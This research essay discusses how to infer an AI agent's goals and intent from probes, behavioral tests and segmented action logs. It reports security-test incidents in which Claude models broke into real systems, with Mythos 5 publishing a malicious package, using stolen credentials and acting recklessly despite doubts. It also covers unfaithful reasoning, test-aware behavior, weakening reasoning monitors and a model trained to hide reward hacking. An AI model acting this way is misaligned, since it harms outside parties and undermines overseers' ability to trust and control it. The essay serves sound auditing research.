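The first setting reveals little about subgoals because every route needs the key. The second is more informative. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. But fewer than 3% of all moves were non-optimal, so only about one move in 50 was a mistake toward the key. Random mistakes would go toward the key perhaps half the time, since nearly every step in a grid leads either toward a given square or away from it. The bias toward the key is probably real, since the model also favored the route with the key in the third setting, but the bias is weaker than the 75% suggests.

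Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, "get the key" might be a fair description of what the model was doing in some of those runs. The symbol for a key might also only make certain moves more likely, without the model representing "have the key" as an outcome. Their analysis of the model's activity can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it used grids without keys and the probes had no label for one.

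#### A blurred map

For that analysis, they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. Given the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70% of squares. In grids 11 squares wide, it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. That may be true, but Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with a hidden layer of about this size can learn a good deal by itself, so a control task would make the result easier to trust.

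The decoded maps often marked several neighboring squares as the agent or the goal, and they missed many walls. Still, the most likely square for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from its true position, even in the largest grids.

If the model acts on an imprecise map, some of its mistakes should be correct moves on that map. Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and found that 57.9% of the model's errors were correct there. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from the lack of a goal. However, the figure needs a baseline. In open areas, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a fair share of random errors would also be correct on the decoded map. Overall, the model's moves fit the decoded map slightly less well than the real one (82.5% against about 87%).

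The fit improved when the researchers allowed for uncertainty by considering up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal. But it would improve for almost any agent, because considering more positions gives each move more chances to count as correct.

#### What reasoning changed

After the model had written its reasoning, the probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to read. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate probe to output the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its earlier guesses to fill in later ones. It identified the next move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing.

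For sequences of five or more moves, the order reversed, and the probe did better with activity from before reasoning than with the later activity. Using the earlier activity, it got all of the first five moves correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would almost never get five in a row, but paths through a grid have long straight stretches, so repeating one direction would also beat chance. The activity contains some information about a plan, but far less than in the Sokoban network, where probes could predict most box movements 50 steps ahead.

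The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activity represents from the layout of the grid toward the next action. Alternatively, the model may no longer need to keep the plan in the activity they probed, because it can refer back to the plan it has written.

#### Where the edits failed

In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by copying in its activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Changing a single layer had no effect at the tokens that separate the prompt from the reply, the kind of tokens from which the probes had decoded the map. The model's choices shifted only when the researchers changed every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the one just before the answer.

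Replacing all the activity at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing the activity just before the answer may only insert a different answer. Probes can decode a map from the model's activity, but neither replacement shows that the model uses this map to choose its moves, so the map's role in those choices is still unknown.

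## What can segmented behavior show about the intent of an AI system?

In the grid experiments, researchers told the model its goal and studied how the model pursued it. People who investigate an AI system after it has caused harm want to infer its goal from a log of its actions, which they can divide into stretches such as "open an account" and "copy the files".

An agent brings about many outcomes without trying to, so a definition of intent has to exclude them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in terms of the agent's reasons for acting. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that action were also certain to cause the outcome.

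In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Using invented numbers, suppose the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 60 to Bob.

| | Burn the garage | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 40 | 0 |
| Bob gets the insurance money either way | 40 | 100 |
| Alice loses her car either way | 40 | 0 |

If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect it. If he were certain to lose the car anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend that loss, though he foresaw it. (Some legal definitions also count almost certain side effects as intended.) Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on what it believed. Suppose Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who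 turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

The definition also counts means as intended, so intent is easier to establish than a subgoal. In the walled grid, the route planner fetches the key only because the door is locked. If it were certain to have the key anyway, walking straight to the door would be at least as good. The planner therefore intends to have the key, even though it never sets that as a subgoal.

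Ward and colleagues offer a behavioral test of intent for observers who can't examine an agent's beliefs. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. When researchers put the coin in front of the CoinRun agent that ignored coins, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its intent. GPT-4, told to make a user say "banana", hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple.

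The test provably agrees with the first definition if the agent makes the best choice under every such change and changes its choice only when it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions only roughly, and the test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the added sentence named the explosive and made the danger obvious.

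### Is there a fact about what the agent is aiming at?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They criticize a measure based on how well the hypothesis "this agent is pursuing goal G" predicts the agent's behavior. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so a random walk fits the hypothesis as well as any other behavior. If there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a second mouse allows more explanations, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival or may have a poor sense of smell.

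Some researchers don't think that looking inside an AI system solves the problem of identifying its goal. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. In their experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that received the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because separately trained networks can store the same solution in different arrangements of weights, while a probe usually reads the activity of a single network.

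The complaint about ability has a better answer. An agent that fails may lack the skill rather than the goal, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what an agent achieves with what its abilities allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size but always picked the two blocks it judged tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm, and the model's average 16.5 cm, the model scores 0.75, because its 1.5 cm gain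 over random is three quarters of the simulated builder's 2 cm gain.

Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this approach could, in theory, handle cases like the missing cheese. But it measures how hard an agent works at a goal the researcher has chosen, so a low score could mean that the agent was careless or that it was working on something else.

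Their point about fine distinctions between goals still holds too. But some attributions of intent are worse than others, since moving the coin was enough to rule one out. An investigator can often reject a proposed intent without knowing exactly which one is right.

### Boundaries that the software draws

The log of a language-model agent already contains divisions. The agent works in a loop. The model reads its *context* (all the text it currently has as input), writes some reasoning, and calls a tool, such as a web search. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. The model may also write a plan, use a named skill, or hand part of the job to a subagent.

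*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy, a condition for when it ends, and an interface through which other programs can call it. The first three match the parts of an option. Many skills are looser in practice. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) explains that calling a skill usually just loads a file of instructions into the context, and the same model carries on. A subagent starts with a fresh context, works separately, and returns only its final answer.

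| Entry in the log | What it marks | Does it work like an option? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One operation by the software | Only as a single action |
| Skill | The moment when instructions enter the context | Partly: it has a start but no enforced end |
| Subagent | A separate run with its own input and answer | Yes, if its inputs and outputs are well defined |
| Written plan | Text that the model produced | No: nothing makes the model follow it |

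The boundary around a subagent affects performance. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that, on 64 long tasks, subagents did better than a single agent with the same instructions when those instructions specified inputs and outputs. When the instructions rarely did so, the single agent did as well or better.

It is harder to say whether the model's aims change at these boundaries. A subagent receives only what the main agent passes to it, so its assigned task begins and ends with its segment. But the same model often runs the main agent and all its subagents, and any tendencies it acquired in training are present in every context. Subagents with different tasks could therefore be pursuing the same aim.

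To test whether the segments of an agent's log match its subgoals, researchers would have to label the segments, check whether the network's activity changes from one aim to another at the boundaries, and then swap that activity. No published study appears to have done this for agent logs. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for written reasoning. It divided the reasoning into sentences and found that those that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had an unusually large effect on the rest. Some of the model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between words, also concentrated on particular sentences. But planning and reconsidering are steps in solving one problem, and a model can take many such steps without changing its aim. Similarly, the change that Arghal and colleagues found in a model's activity before and after it reasoned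 about a move need not reflect a change of aim.

### Real break-ins during a simulated exercise

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company examined four such incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each test asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a fictional target. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet.

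The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose log contains 1,881 actions. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, because it expected the fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

An observer could easily divide this log into "get an email account", "get a phone number", "publish the package" and "use the credentials". It is also fairly clear that Mythos 5 wanted a phone number in order to open an email account. When it failed to get a number, it found an email provider it could use instead, as one would expect if the number mattered only as a way to get the account.

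The segments reveal much less about the intent behind the whole run, because the same actions fit four different explanations. Mythos 5 may have believed that everything was simulated, or that the systems were real but part of the exercise. It may have suspected that it could harm outsiders and carried on regardless, or it may have wanted to harm them.

#### What the models wrote and what they did

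Anthropic at first relied mainly on the models' written reasoning. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. Outside researchers objected that written reasoning doesn't capture everything that determines a model's behavior, and suggested giving the models evidence that the targets were real to see whether they stopped.

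The September assessment included such tests. Researchers cut a log at a chosen point, edited what the model had just read or written, and had the model continue from there many times. The "internal model" in the table is an unreleased research model that broke into another company's system.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went ahead in about 45% either way |
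| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Internal model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | It stopped in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
| Internal model | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the target was real | It stopped in every run |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of runs, against 69% before |
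| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target forbidding access | It acted against the target in 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | It never acted against the target |

Opus 4.7's behavior fits its stated reasons quite well. It had written that its target was a real company but was part of the exercise, and its actions depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the company was real.

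Mythos 5's behavior fits its stated reasons badly. If it had gone ahead because it believed the target was simulated, it should have gone ahead less often when it wrote that the target might be real, but it didn't. Its behavior also doesn't fit a desire to harm real companies, because it stopped when it learned for certain that the target was one. The results fit a model that carries on unless it is certain it will do harm. In Ward and colleagues' terms, it intended to publish the package as a means of getting the flag, while any harm to outsiders was a side effect that it had reason to foresee.

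Anthropic calls this recklessness. It also concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, partly because the model missed evidence during the run that it could recognize elsewhere. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model often didn't raise the question. The original had also been told in its instructions that there was no internet access, which is a fair reason to doubt that one realistic web page is real, but not to doubt hundreds.

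#### Beliefs that moved with the software

The researchers also asked the model at many points in the log whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on the package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package. Around action 1,690, the software condensed the model's history to make room for more, and the figure rose to about 40%.

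The model's stated beliefs changed at a boundary that the software had drawn, but its aim apparently did not, since it was looking for the same flag before and after the jump. This is only one run, but an investigator who treated every sudden change in a model's statements as a change of intent would have been wrong here.

Another test raises doubts about whether long, steady segments reflect firm aims. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Some of the persistence in a long "publish the package" segment may therefore have come from the model reading its own recent actions and continuing in the same way.

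#### What the internal evidence added

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a network's activity into ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described its surroundings as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these actions (19%), the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. A second tool showed that words of doubt, such as "perhaps", were slightly more prominent in the model's activity when it described its surroundings as simulated than in comparable passages (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

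This hints that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the translation tool can invent things, and the 19% would be more informative if compared with the figure for runs in environments that really were simulated. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. The edited logs are better evidence because they show what the model's actions depended on.

The company concluded that the models had pursued their assigned task, and it found no sign of any further goal. It also withdrew its July claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described the incidents as partly a problem with the models themselves.

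Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better because their training improved them or because they realized that someone was testing them, and a log of good behavior fits both explanations.

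Anthropic's simulated version of the security test has a related problem. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

Investigators also can't count on written reasoning to stay as informative as it is now. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of some Claude models' reasoning to the system that rewards them in training. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, making it a poorer guide to intent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without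 visible reasoning, so that reasoning is becoming a less complete record.

### Looking for an aim that someone planted

Nobody knows for certain what Mythos 5 intended, so the incident can't show how reliable these methods are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) created a case with a known answer. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

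Access beyond behavior clearly helped, but the successful teams searched the training data as well as the network's activity, so it is unclear how much the activity alone contributed. In later audits, AI agents did the investigating. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent found the planted aim in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing agents on 56 models with planted behaviors. Tools that read internal activity sometimes helped, but the agents did best with tools that only prompted the model and analyzed its replies.

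### From a log to an intent

Predictive correspondence is enough for an operator who wants to use a log like Mythos 5's to predict what the agent will do next. If the agent is in a "get an email account" segment and one provider rejects it, it will probably try another. The operator can act on that forecast without knowing the agent's intent, but can't infer the intent from the forecast, because the same forecast follows from all four explanations of the run.

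Decodable correspondence requires a probe to identify the current segment from the network's activity more accurately than a classifier that reads only the latest lines of the log. The activity also encodes those lines, so without this comparison the probe might be relying on them alone. If the probe outperformed the classifier, that would mean the model tracks where it is in the task. But a model that was only reading another agent's log might also track that agent's place in the task.

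Investigators can get causal evidence by changing the log or by changing activity inside the network, and the two support different claims. They could restart Mythos 5 in the middle of its search for a phone number and give it a working email account. If it dropped the search, they could say it had wanted the number as a means to the account. To show that the number was a subgoal, they would have to find the network activity that represents it, replace that with the activity for another target, and see the model pursue that target. Anthropic edited the logs but reported no such replacement. Its evidence supports the claim that Mythos 5 meant to publish the package and was reckless about who might install it, but does not show whether the network ever represented "publish the package" as a unit.
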